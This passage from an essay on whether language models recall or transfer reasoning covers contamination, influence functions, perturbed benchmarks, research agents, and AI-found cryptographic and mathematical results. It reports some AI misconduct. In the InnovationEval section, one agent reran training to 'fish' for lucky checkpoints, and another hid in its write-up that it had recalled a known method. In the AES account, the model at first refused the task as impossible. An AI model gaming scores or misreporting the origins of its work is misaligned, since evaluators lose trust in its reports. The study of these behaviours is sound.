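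They also say that all their methods rank the subject areas in the same order, but the results for the rewritten questions don't fit this. Accuracy on the indirect versions fell by 19.8 points in ethics, which belongs to the humanities, the area with the fewest flagged questions, but by only 5.1 points in mathematics. The audit gives good reason to think that some MMLU questions are contaminated, but we can't tell from it how much of any model's score depends on recall.

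### Tracing an answer to training documents

Influence functions start from the model's answer and look for the training documents behind it. They estimate how the probability of the answer would change if one document were missing, without training the model again:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. ∇L(z) describes how training on document z would change the model's weights, and ∇L(q) describes which changes to the weights would affect the answer q. H describes how sharply the loss over all the training data rises when the weights move in each direction. The score is high when training on the document makes the answer more probable.

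In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

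For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but the researchers found them in documents that ranked lower.

The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a procedure instead. For slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope on 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and on all 20 in the larger one. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. These results suggest that models use near transfer on such questions, not only recall.

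The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so they could have excluded a rare document containing the exact answer. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the later fine-tuning and studied only easy mathematics that the models could already do reliably. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that examples helped across fields, and that hard mathematics problems and easy programming tasks helped most.

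More fundamentally, influence functions may not find the right documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that support particular facts. If a model learned a fact only when trained with its supporting sentences, the influence functions should have ranked those sentences highly. But at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and on Wikipedia text the best result was 26%. Many of the others mentioned only one part. The method did better on grammar, with up to 86% for one pattern.

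The same experiment shows that a model can answer a factual question correctly without having learned the answer from a sentence that states it. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. A model trained without the relevant sentences still got about 400 of those right. The filter used to remove those sentences may have missed some, and other clues may have been enough to pick the right answer from a list.

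This weakens the negative finding by Ruis and colleagues, since a method that often misses the sentence a fact came from could also miss a stored answer to an arithmetic problem. The positive finding holds up better, because documents about slopes would be unlikely to reach the top 100 out of 5 million repeatedly by chance for questions about slopes.

Researchers can also change the training data and measure the effect. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) trained models on written instructions for invented programs and then asked them to carry the programs out. Instructions alone were not enough, but after Qwen3-14B was first trained on other programs with both instructions and examples, it reached 37% accuracy on programs for which it had only instructions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in part of the training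 data for Olmo-3-7B. The nonsense phrase then improved the model's answers about as much as the usual instruction does, because the model had learned which kind of text follows the phrase, regardless of its meaning. Both experiments support the view that models learn procedures from their training data but may need the right examples or cue to use them.

### Recall as an ability

Contamination makes a test score misleading as a measure of reasoning, but the recalled answers are still correct. Some questions can be answered only by recall. As Nwadike and colleagues point out, a person who has never seen the term "appeal to ignorance" can't work it out from the question. And if a lab has a broken light bulb, a model that recites the solution is as useful as one that works it out.

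Memorized text is useful to a user only if the model will produce it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out within 100,000 attempts per passage, even with the preceding text as a prompt. Hazardous content that a model can reproduce matters for safeguards because it is useful to whoever asks for it, even if the model can't adapt it to anything new.

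## Near transfer: variants of cases seen in training

Searching training data for the exact words of a test question misses semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. Some researchers study the effect of these near cases by finding duplicates in the training data and measuring how much they raise scores. Others change a known problem and test whether the model still solves it.

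### How common semantic duplicates are

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of items from two programming tests. MBPP consists of short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces of competition problems with longer descriptions. For each test item, a language model judged whether the 100 most similar texts in each part of the training data were duplicates. It found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

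The definition of a duplicate is generous, since it includes training items that pose a broader problem than the test item or supply the key idea for solving it. MBPP exercises are also so basic that any large collection of code will contain their solutions. The 100% figure therefore reflects how basic the exercises are as well as how contaminated the data is.

Developers try to keep test items out of their training data, mostly by removing texts that share a run of words or characters with a test. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed.

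| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared run of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared run of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A filter that caught the rest would have to remove a lot of ordinary teaching material, because a lesson on flattening a list duplicates a test question about flattening a list. Some exact copies also got through. At least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test were in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training, an error its developers have since fixed.

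### Training a model on duplicates

To measure how training on duplicates affects test scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three tests in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of the items in one half, then tested it on the original items in both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training items.

The researchers used the 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, one of the tests. MuSR's creators generated each story from a tree of facts and inferences that leads to the culprit. The researchers could therefore make a duplicate by writing a new story from the same tree, with or without changing branches that do not affect the answer. The table gives results for the most heavily altered MuSR duplicates and for paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles. The last column gives the score on a related control test before and after training.

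| Test | Trained on | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
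| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

Accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points on both halves of MuSR. Remembered answers can't explain the gain on the half left out of training, because the training data contained neither those mysteries nor duplicates of them. The model must have learned something about how to solve MuSR mysteries in general. It may have learned part of this from Opus 4.5's worked solutions, since solutions from a better teacher model led to larger gains.

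On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly with the copied exercises, while semantic duplicates helped almost equally with both halves of the test. Repeated wording may encourage recall while varied wording helps the model learn a method, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because the model had already trained on about half of the test. Training on paraphrased puzzles hardly helped, and training on puzzles that were also reordered and moved to new subjects lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

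Unlike training on duplicates, training on texts that were only similar in topic did not improve accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same on MuSR and MBPP and fell to 22.9% on ZebraLogic.

#### How shallow is the generalization?

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to other items in the same test but not to related tests. Scores on their control tests stayed flat, but they call this only weak evidence against wider transfer. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 scored about 28% on it, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing. The test is so hard for the model that its score could stay flat even if it had become better at solving mysteries. The control for ZebraLogic asks science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

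HumanEval, another set of programming problems, was the only control that both closely resembled its test, MBPP, and was not too hard for the model. Olmo 3 already scored 55.3% on it, and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised this to 67.0%. This is a single result, and exact copies did not have the same effect, but it suggests that training on duplicates can teach a model more than how to pass one test.

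#### Duplicates at natural rates

In these experiments the model trained only on duplicates, whereas in real training data they are rare. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a realistic rate from MBPP. Of the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an exercise, 40% were duplicates:

0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples

They then applied this rate to MuSR, because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data. In a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples, they replaced 500 with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, they compared the models with ones trained only on ordinary examples. On the mysteries without duplicates, Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 each gained 11.4 points and Qwen3 gained 9.9. On the mysteries with duplicates, the gains were between 13 and 17 points.

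Some of Olmo 3's gain comes from a decline in its comparison model, whose accuracy on the mysteries without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The Qwen results are better evidence, because the comparison models there improved with training and the difference was already clear after five passes.

The experiment's rate of duplicates may still be too high for a whole test. Each mystery had only its natural share of duplicates, but together they made up 5% of the training data. If each of the 257 exercises in the MBPP test set had separate duplicates at the same rate, they would fill about 10% of Olmo 3's training data, which is hard to believe for a single beginners' test. Many texts probably count as duplicates of several exercises, so the total share would be smaller than in the experiment. The gain of 10 to 11 points shows that a small share of duplicates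 can matter, but researchers can't subtract it from a published score as a correction.

### Changing the numbers in school problems

Researchers who cannot see the training data can change a known problem and check whether the score falls. The scrambled alphabets in the letter-string puzzles were one such change. The best-known example in mathematics is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024 and based on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems.

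GSM-Symbolic uses templates, which treat the names, numbers and other details of a problem as variables and add constraints and a step-by-step solution (*LPDS*, 2026). In a simple template, somebody might buy x boxes of y pens and give away z pens, and the question would be how many are left. The constraint is that z cannot be greater than xy, and the answer is always xy − z. With 6 boxes of 4 pens and 5 given away, the answer is 19. With 13 boxes of 12 pens and 27 given away, it is 129. A model that has only stored the answer to the first problem will get the second wrong.

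Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 problems and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, reported that accuracy was consistently lower on the new versions, and took this as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again and found much weaker evidence. A model that struggles with one version of a problem will probably struggle with the others, so fifty versions don't count as fifty independent tests. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

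They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. For the two versions of the pen problem, this gives

log 6 + log 4 + log 5 ≈ 2.1

log 13 + log 12 + log 27 ≈ 3.6

Both versions require the same reasoning, but the second requires harder arithmetic. The size of the numbers explained the change in four of the eight models. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked the model to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

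These results undermine the original conclusion, since a model that fails only because the numbers are larger struggles with arithmetic, which is a different fault from having memorized the answers. They do not prove that the other models solved the new versions equally well, because a test based on 100 templates can easily miss a small drop. The retest also covered only open-weight models such as Phi-2 and Gemma-7B, which are old and small by current standards.

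### Changed competition problems and newer models

Tests on harder mathematics show a large difference between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 ways and tested eight models on them. The frontier models lost little accuracy, but the open-weight models' average accuracy fell by as much as 55%. All eight models faced the same changes, so the changes alone can't explain the difference.

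*RIDE* (2025) used a language model to rewrite competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's accuracy fell from 26.67% to 10% on the AIME problems, but only from 70% to 60% on problems from the easier AMC competition. The rewriting deliberately makes the problems more difficult, so a model that had memorized nothing would also do worse. To separate the effects of memorization and difficulty, the researchers would have needed unfamiliar problems as difficult as the rewritten ones.

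The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which uses 544 simple prompts that almost anyone can answer. The prompts come in groups of four closely related ones, and a typical task is to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average success rate fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across a whole group.

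Occasional random errors would explain much of this drop. If each of four answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, all four would be right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images. The results therefore show that the best models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions, but not that a change of wording causes them.

### When a familiar problem misleads

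Changed problems are more informative when the change makes the memorized answer wrong. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday, and the solver has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the last day to Monday, which removes the trick because Monday is three days after Friday. A model may still answer that Friday is the horse.

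Fascendini and colleagues made 30 pairs like this and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. By contrast, a group of 100 adults solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the answer relied on a trick that the question did not need.

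The researchers also tested whether memory was responsible by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models that reproduced more of the riddles also solved more of them. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that stored answers caused some of the errors, because a general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores.

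The comparison with people is less convincing. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorized answer to mislead them. The models also answered without extended reasoning, which gave them little chance to notice the change. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over both kinds of riddle, so memorizing the originals does not make the failure unavoidable.

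Models that reason at length have made the same mistake. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals, but the error rates on the altered versions were high:

| Model | Wrong answers on altered puzzles |
|---|---|
| o3 | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.6% |
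| GPT-4o | 70.5% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues credit reasoning for a 30-point gain in ChatGPT, but they compare two different models, o3 and GPT-4o, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Some of the puzzles also have debatable answers. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using a bridge or getting its fur wet, and the solver has to say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. Error rates on puzzles like this depend partly on the quality of the questions. Models released since these two studies may also do better.

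A model might also fail because it cannot solve the altered puzzle at all. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested this by making difficult puzzles trivial, then retelling the trivial versions in a new setting. Every model did better on the retold versions, although they required the same reasoning. The models' wrong answers to the trivial versions were often the answers to the original puzzles. Together, these results suggest that the familiar wording caused the failures.

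*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) altered elementary-school problems and found that models generally did better on the new versions when the prompt also contained the original and its solution. A model working from memory may treat the new problem as the old one and give the old answer. When the prompt contains both versions, the model can compare them and find the difference.

### Misleading stories and human students

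People make similar mistakes when they have a stored case to draw on. *Abstract Knowledge and Reliance on Similarity in Statistical Problem Solving* (Micco, 1993) describes an experiment, published in 1984, in which the psychologist Brian Ross taught beginners four principles of probability, each with a worked problem. In one problem, readers of a film magazine choose baby photographs of actresses.

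The test problems used either a new story, such as IBM scientists choosing computers, or a familiar one, such as newspaper readers choosing baby photographs of Canadian prime ministers. Compared with a new story, students solved more problems when a familiar story came with the same principle as before, but made more mistakes when it came with a different but related principle.

Two of the principles were permutations and combinations, which differ in whether order matters. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three photographs out of ten in order, but only 720 / 6 = 120 if the order does not matter. A student who remembers the baby photographs and copies the wrong formula will be wrong by a factor of six, even if the arithmetic is correct.

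A familiar story can also mislead students who have the right formula. *Reminding-based Learning* (Ross, 1990) describes earlier experiments in which students learned a formula from a problem where, for example, n stood for the number of mechanics and r for the number of cars. In a new problem about mechanics and cars, students tended to assign the letters the same way, even when the correct assignment was the reverse. They did this even when the new problem was about teachers and classrooms, so they were matching people with people and things with things instead of working out each number's role.

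These students were beginners, but resemblance can also mislead people who understand the principle. In one experiment, Micco trained half of the participants until they understood the principles. These participants were still more likely to use the wrong method when a problem's story resembled a training problem with a related principle than when the story was new. A model's errors on altered riddles show that resemblance can lead it to use a stored answer before checking whether it fits. They therefore do not prove that the model cannot reason.

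### Inflated recall or ordinary skill?

On one interpretation, near transfer is little better than recall and makes models look more capable than they are. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen only three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. Solving the fourth problem may take real reasoning, but solving the 10,001st may be closer to "muscle memory". The murder mysteries fit this interpretation, since practice on one half of them raised scores on the other half. Remembering a riddle also helps a model answer the original but misleads it when a detail changes, as the errors on altered riddles show.

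The other interpretation is that most skilled work consists of near transfer. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes Gordon Logan's 1988 theory that people start with a general procedure but remember the solutions they work out, and with practice come to retrieve answers instead of computing them. One piece of evidence is that people do better on problems they have already practiced. An accountant's thousandth tax return is easier than the first partly because the accountant remembers earlier solutions, and clients don't consider the accountant less skilled for that.

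Reusing old cases can also help people learn a principle. In one experiment in Ross's 1990 report, students received cues linking new problems to earlier ones and had to decide whether each cue was appropriate. They later sorted 47% of problems correctly for principles that had been cued, compared with 30% for principles that had not. In an earlier version, students used the cues without having to judge them, and the cues had no effect on sorting. Ross had not yet compared the two versions in a single experiment, but the results suggest that people learn from reusing an old case partly by checking whether it fits.

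Spiesberger and colleagues consider a similar defense of near transfer in AI. If developers tried to include every common task in the training data, models might be useful even if their generalization were mostly shallow. They accept this as a valid objection to their concern, but doubt that covering many cases is the same in practice as being able to handle new ones. They also warn against reading their study as a debunking of AI, since it finds that benchmark gains are partly shallow, not illusory.

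Near transfer is a real ability, and it may be all the ability a user with a routine problem needs. After its training, Olmo 3 solved about 87% of MuSR mysteries it had not seen, compared with 66% before. The score is inflated only as a measure of a broader ability, such as solving detective puzzles of any kind.

On most tests, a model that always reuses the answer from the closest familiar case can score as well as one that first checks whether the case fits, because the problems that look familiar also have the familiar answer. The difference matters in skilled work. An accountant, for example, has to notice when a client's situation has changed and last year's treatment no longer applies.

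## Far transfer: evidence from research problems

Riddles and school exercises are poor tests of far transfer, because a large model has probably trained on a close case for most of them. Research problems that nobody has solved are better tests, because their answers can't be in the training data, so a model that solves one can't have recalled the answer.

A problem can be listed as open even though someone has already solved it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier. Scientific American reports that AI tools later helped change the status of about 100 more to "solved", mostly by searching the literature for existing solutions, which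 is useful but isn't transfer.

A correct solution to a truly open problem can also have an explanation other than far transfer. The literature may contain a close precedent. Bloom suspected that modern techniques unknown to Erdős would settle many of the obscure problems. A human partner may have supplied the main idea, or the system may have tried many ideas and kept the one that passed a check.

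The last explanation is powerful because a reliable check turns rare luck into steady success. Suppose one attempt in a thousand solves a problem. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99% for 5,000. The check discards the failures, so the model doesn't have to recognize in advance which idea is promising. Search does not rule out far transfer, though. The successful attempt still has to contain the right idea, and the model may have taken that idea from a distant field.

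### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether AI agents can invent a machine-learning technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents had to find a technique that was new to them and improved on a strong baseline by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They did not have to rediscover SDPO itself. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

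GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at similar running times the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Sol's small gain does not look like far transfer either. Owen and Bye think it came from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. The write-up hardly acknowledged those methods, although Sol's reasoning showed where its method came from.

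The agents searched for better methods, but each check took a lot of compute and gave a noisy score. When they made little progress, both reran nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This kind of search finds lucky runs instead of better methods, because each rerun gives a useless method another chance to score well. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing.

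#### Models that already knew the method

While Epoch AI was preparing its results, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye tested two of them and also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Access to SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, from earlier methods |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
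| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score of the models, from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |
| Claude Fable 5 | Paper in the prompt | Still below the original score |

Prior knowledge changes what the test measures. Sol had to come up with an idea and make it work, whereas Astra could recall the idea. Astra's score therefore shows how well it could rebuild a known method and is almost no evidence of its ability to invent one. Astra searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" during the work but did not mention SDPO in its write-up, so a reader with only the write-up and the score could have mistaken recall for discovery.

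The informed models are still useful as a control. None of them matched the original result despite knowing SDPO, so part of the difficulty must lie in carrying an idea out. If they had matched it, the poor scores of Sol and Fable 5 would mainly reflect a lack of ideas. Fable 5 is the clearest case, because it fell short both with and without the paper. Lampinen and colleagues used a similar control, putting the right training document back in the prompt, but their models then succeeded.

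The result is weaker evidence about far transfer than about invention in general. SDPO does not clearly depend on an idea from outside machine learning, since distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) is a standard technique in that field. An agent could therefore have failed even if the problem required no distant base case. The standard is also high because SDPO is a published success, and research teams that spend a similar budget and find nothing rarely write a paper about it. Epoch AI compared the agents with the paper, not with people who had the same budget and did not know where to start.

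Models have done much better when somebody else chose the problem and wrote the code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight unpublished problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental computing than the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide, and the test does not show where the model's ideas came from. However, the result makes it less likely that the agents in Epoch AI's test failed because models are bad at planning experiments.

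*TasteVal* also scores every task automatically against a fixed goal. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that success is harder to verify in much of AI research.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the scheme's effective key strength. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack threatens no system in use.

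The scheme relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To break it, an attacker has to recover a hidden transformation between two lattices (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack exploits a symmetry, which is a way of moving a lattice onto itself, such as rotating a square grid by a quarter turn.

The idea of using a symmetry was already in the literature. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry could roughly halve the scheme's security. They did not have such a symmetry, and they wrote that their result left HAWK's security unaffected. They also described a 2024 paper in which Luo and colleagues used a different symmetry to break one of HAWK's original assumptions, which the designers then amended.

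In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the technical paper on the attack, Straznickas and Weis credit earlier work for two of the attack's main steps. The search for the symmetry uses an algorithm that the cryptographer Léo Ducas published in 2023, and the final step, recovering the key from the symmetry, comes from van Gent and Pulles. The new contribution was identifying a symmetry that works and showing that Ducas's algorithm can find it.

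All these ideas come from research on lattices, and the closest precedent was about HAWK itself. The approach had, in effect, already been described and only a way to carry it out was missing, so this is near transfer under the working definitions.

Finding the symmetry was still hard. Van Gent and Pulles had told every specialist what kind to look for, and about a year passed before Mythos found one. Straznickas and Weis also quote a report in which the US standards institute NIST said that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number system HAWK uses. Mythos had to find the attack despite that judgment, but it did not have to bring in a solution from another subject. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, likewise finds no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, which it attributes to a more thorough use of well-known tools.

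Search with checking also contributed a lot. Several agents worked on the problem for about 60 hours, with mathematical software and access to published papers, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Of the two that investigated the central idea, one dismissed it too early and the other made it work, so a single attempt might well have missed the attack. The check was also unusually good, because the complete attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK and there is a clear test of whether the recovered key works.

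The human partner, an Anthropic researcher, probably did not supply the idea. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, the researcher mostly advised on matters such as keeping track of ideas and choosing software for the calculations.

#### Encouragement without a clue

The same report describes an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first Mythos would not work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. A researcher then told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Mythos changed its own instructions so that its agents would look for new ideas, and soon found some.

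The researcher next suggested a stronger version of the cipher, with 7 of the full 10 rounds of encryption. In three more substantive messages over the following three days, the researcher rejected easy targets and asked for results worth publishing. Mythos eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it is still far too slow to use.

Gick and Holyoak told students that one of the stories might help. The researcher's messages didn't point Mythos to any earlier case. Their encouragement made Mythos search longer and more ambitiously, so a test without it would have missed the ability. But the messages contained no part of the solution, so human help is a poor explanation of the idea itself.

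Earlier work explains more of this attack, which extends a long line of papers that use the same general approach. The previous best result dates from 2013. Mythos added a new technique, but Anthropic doesn't trace it to another field in its account. Checking the attack was also much harder than for HAWK, because nobody can run it. Mythos tested the idea with mathematics and small experiments, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

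### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open mathematics problems within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science.

Some counterexamples also can't be found by simple trial and error. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes how OpenAI disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. Because this is a claim about growth, disproving it requires a recipe for larger and larger arrangements and a proof that the recipe works; a single arrangement isn't enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the AI contribution to this problem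 autonomous, which suggests that humans contributed little to the solution.

#### 372 results in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these papers solve 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples. If the model had mostly succeeded by the simplest kind of search, trying out objects and testing them, that share should be much larger. However, a system can also search for the steps of a general proof.

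Long searches probably don't explain most of these results. Each took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. Mythos produced a billion tokens for the attack on AES, at least 50 times as many. Human help probably doesn't explain the results either. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't see whether the other prompts contained useful suggestions.

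OpenAI still searched across problems, posing about 4,000 of them, and the model solved or made progress on roughly 9%. A model that could only apply methods from a problem's own field would get much the same results if one famous problem in eleven happened to yield to such a method. The number of solved problems therefore can't show how far from a problem's own field the methods came, and the proofs are better evidence of that.

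#### A construction from ergodic theory

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes the clearest example of a method crossing fields. He often uses a construction from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. It replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with a different kind of object, which can make a hard problem easier. Sauer and Sabine Braun used the construction in a paper about curvature, and Hannah Alpert extended their work.

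OpenAI's solutions to two of the 372 problems use the construction and draw on both papers. Sauer was stunned because he thought the two problems "could not be farther apart".

Sauer had already brought the construction from ergodic theory into geometry, so the model did not have to make that connection. But if the two problems are as far apart as he thinks, his paper with Braun can't be close to both. For at least one problem, the model probably had to recognize that a construction from a distant paper would help, and then adapt it. Another paper might have applied the construction to something closer to that problem, but Sauer would be more likely than most to know of such a paper.

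This makes far transfer the best explanation of at least one of the two solutions. Sauer's account is good evidence about the source of the method because he was writing about his own work, but it is a short reaction from the first days after the release, not a study of the proofs. It can't show how the model found the papers or how many other ideas it tried first.

#### Number theory and the limits of algorithms

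Another of OpenAI's papers settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The problem concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5. The question is whether one algorithm could decide, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the version for fractions had remained open.

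The obvious approach was a kind of mapping. The 1970 result would carry over if a suitable formula could pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula. It relies on two other new results from the same release, including one about elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − 2.

The model's proof is weaker evidence of far transfer than Sauer's example. It used number theory to answer a question about algorithms, but people had connected the two fields long before. The 1970 proof already used number theory, and in 2024 Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano used elliptic curves to settle the problem for a large family of other number systems. The model could therefore build on a well-known connection, although the last part of it was new and difficult.

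#### Great results from familiar methods

A result can be important without drawing on a distant field. The most famous paper in OpenAI's release proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrow, shrinking region. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented but quote a commentator who rates its originality as "nothing much". Combining two methods from the same field is near transfer under the working definitions.

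Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more generous, referring to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. The two judgments are easier to reconcile if we separate how new an idea is from how distant its sources are. A new way of combining two familiar methods can be clever, and other mathematicians may find many uses for it, even if it draws on no other subject.

The zeta result also did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more than three hours of computing. Long search is therefore a more plausible explanation for this result than for most others in the release.

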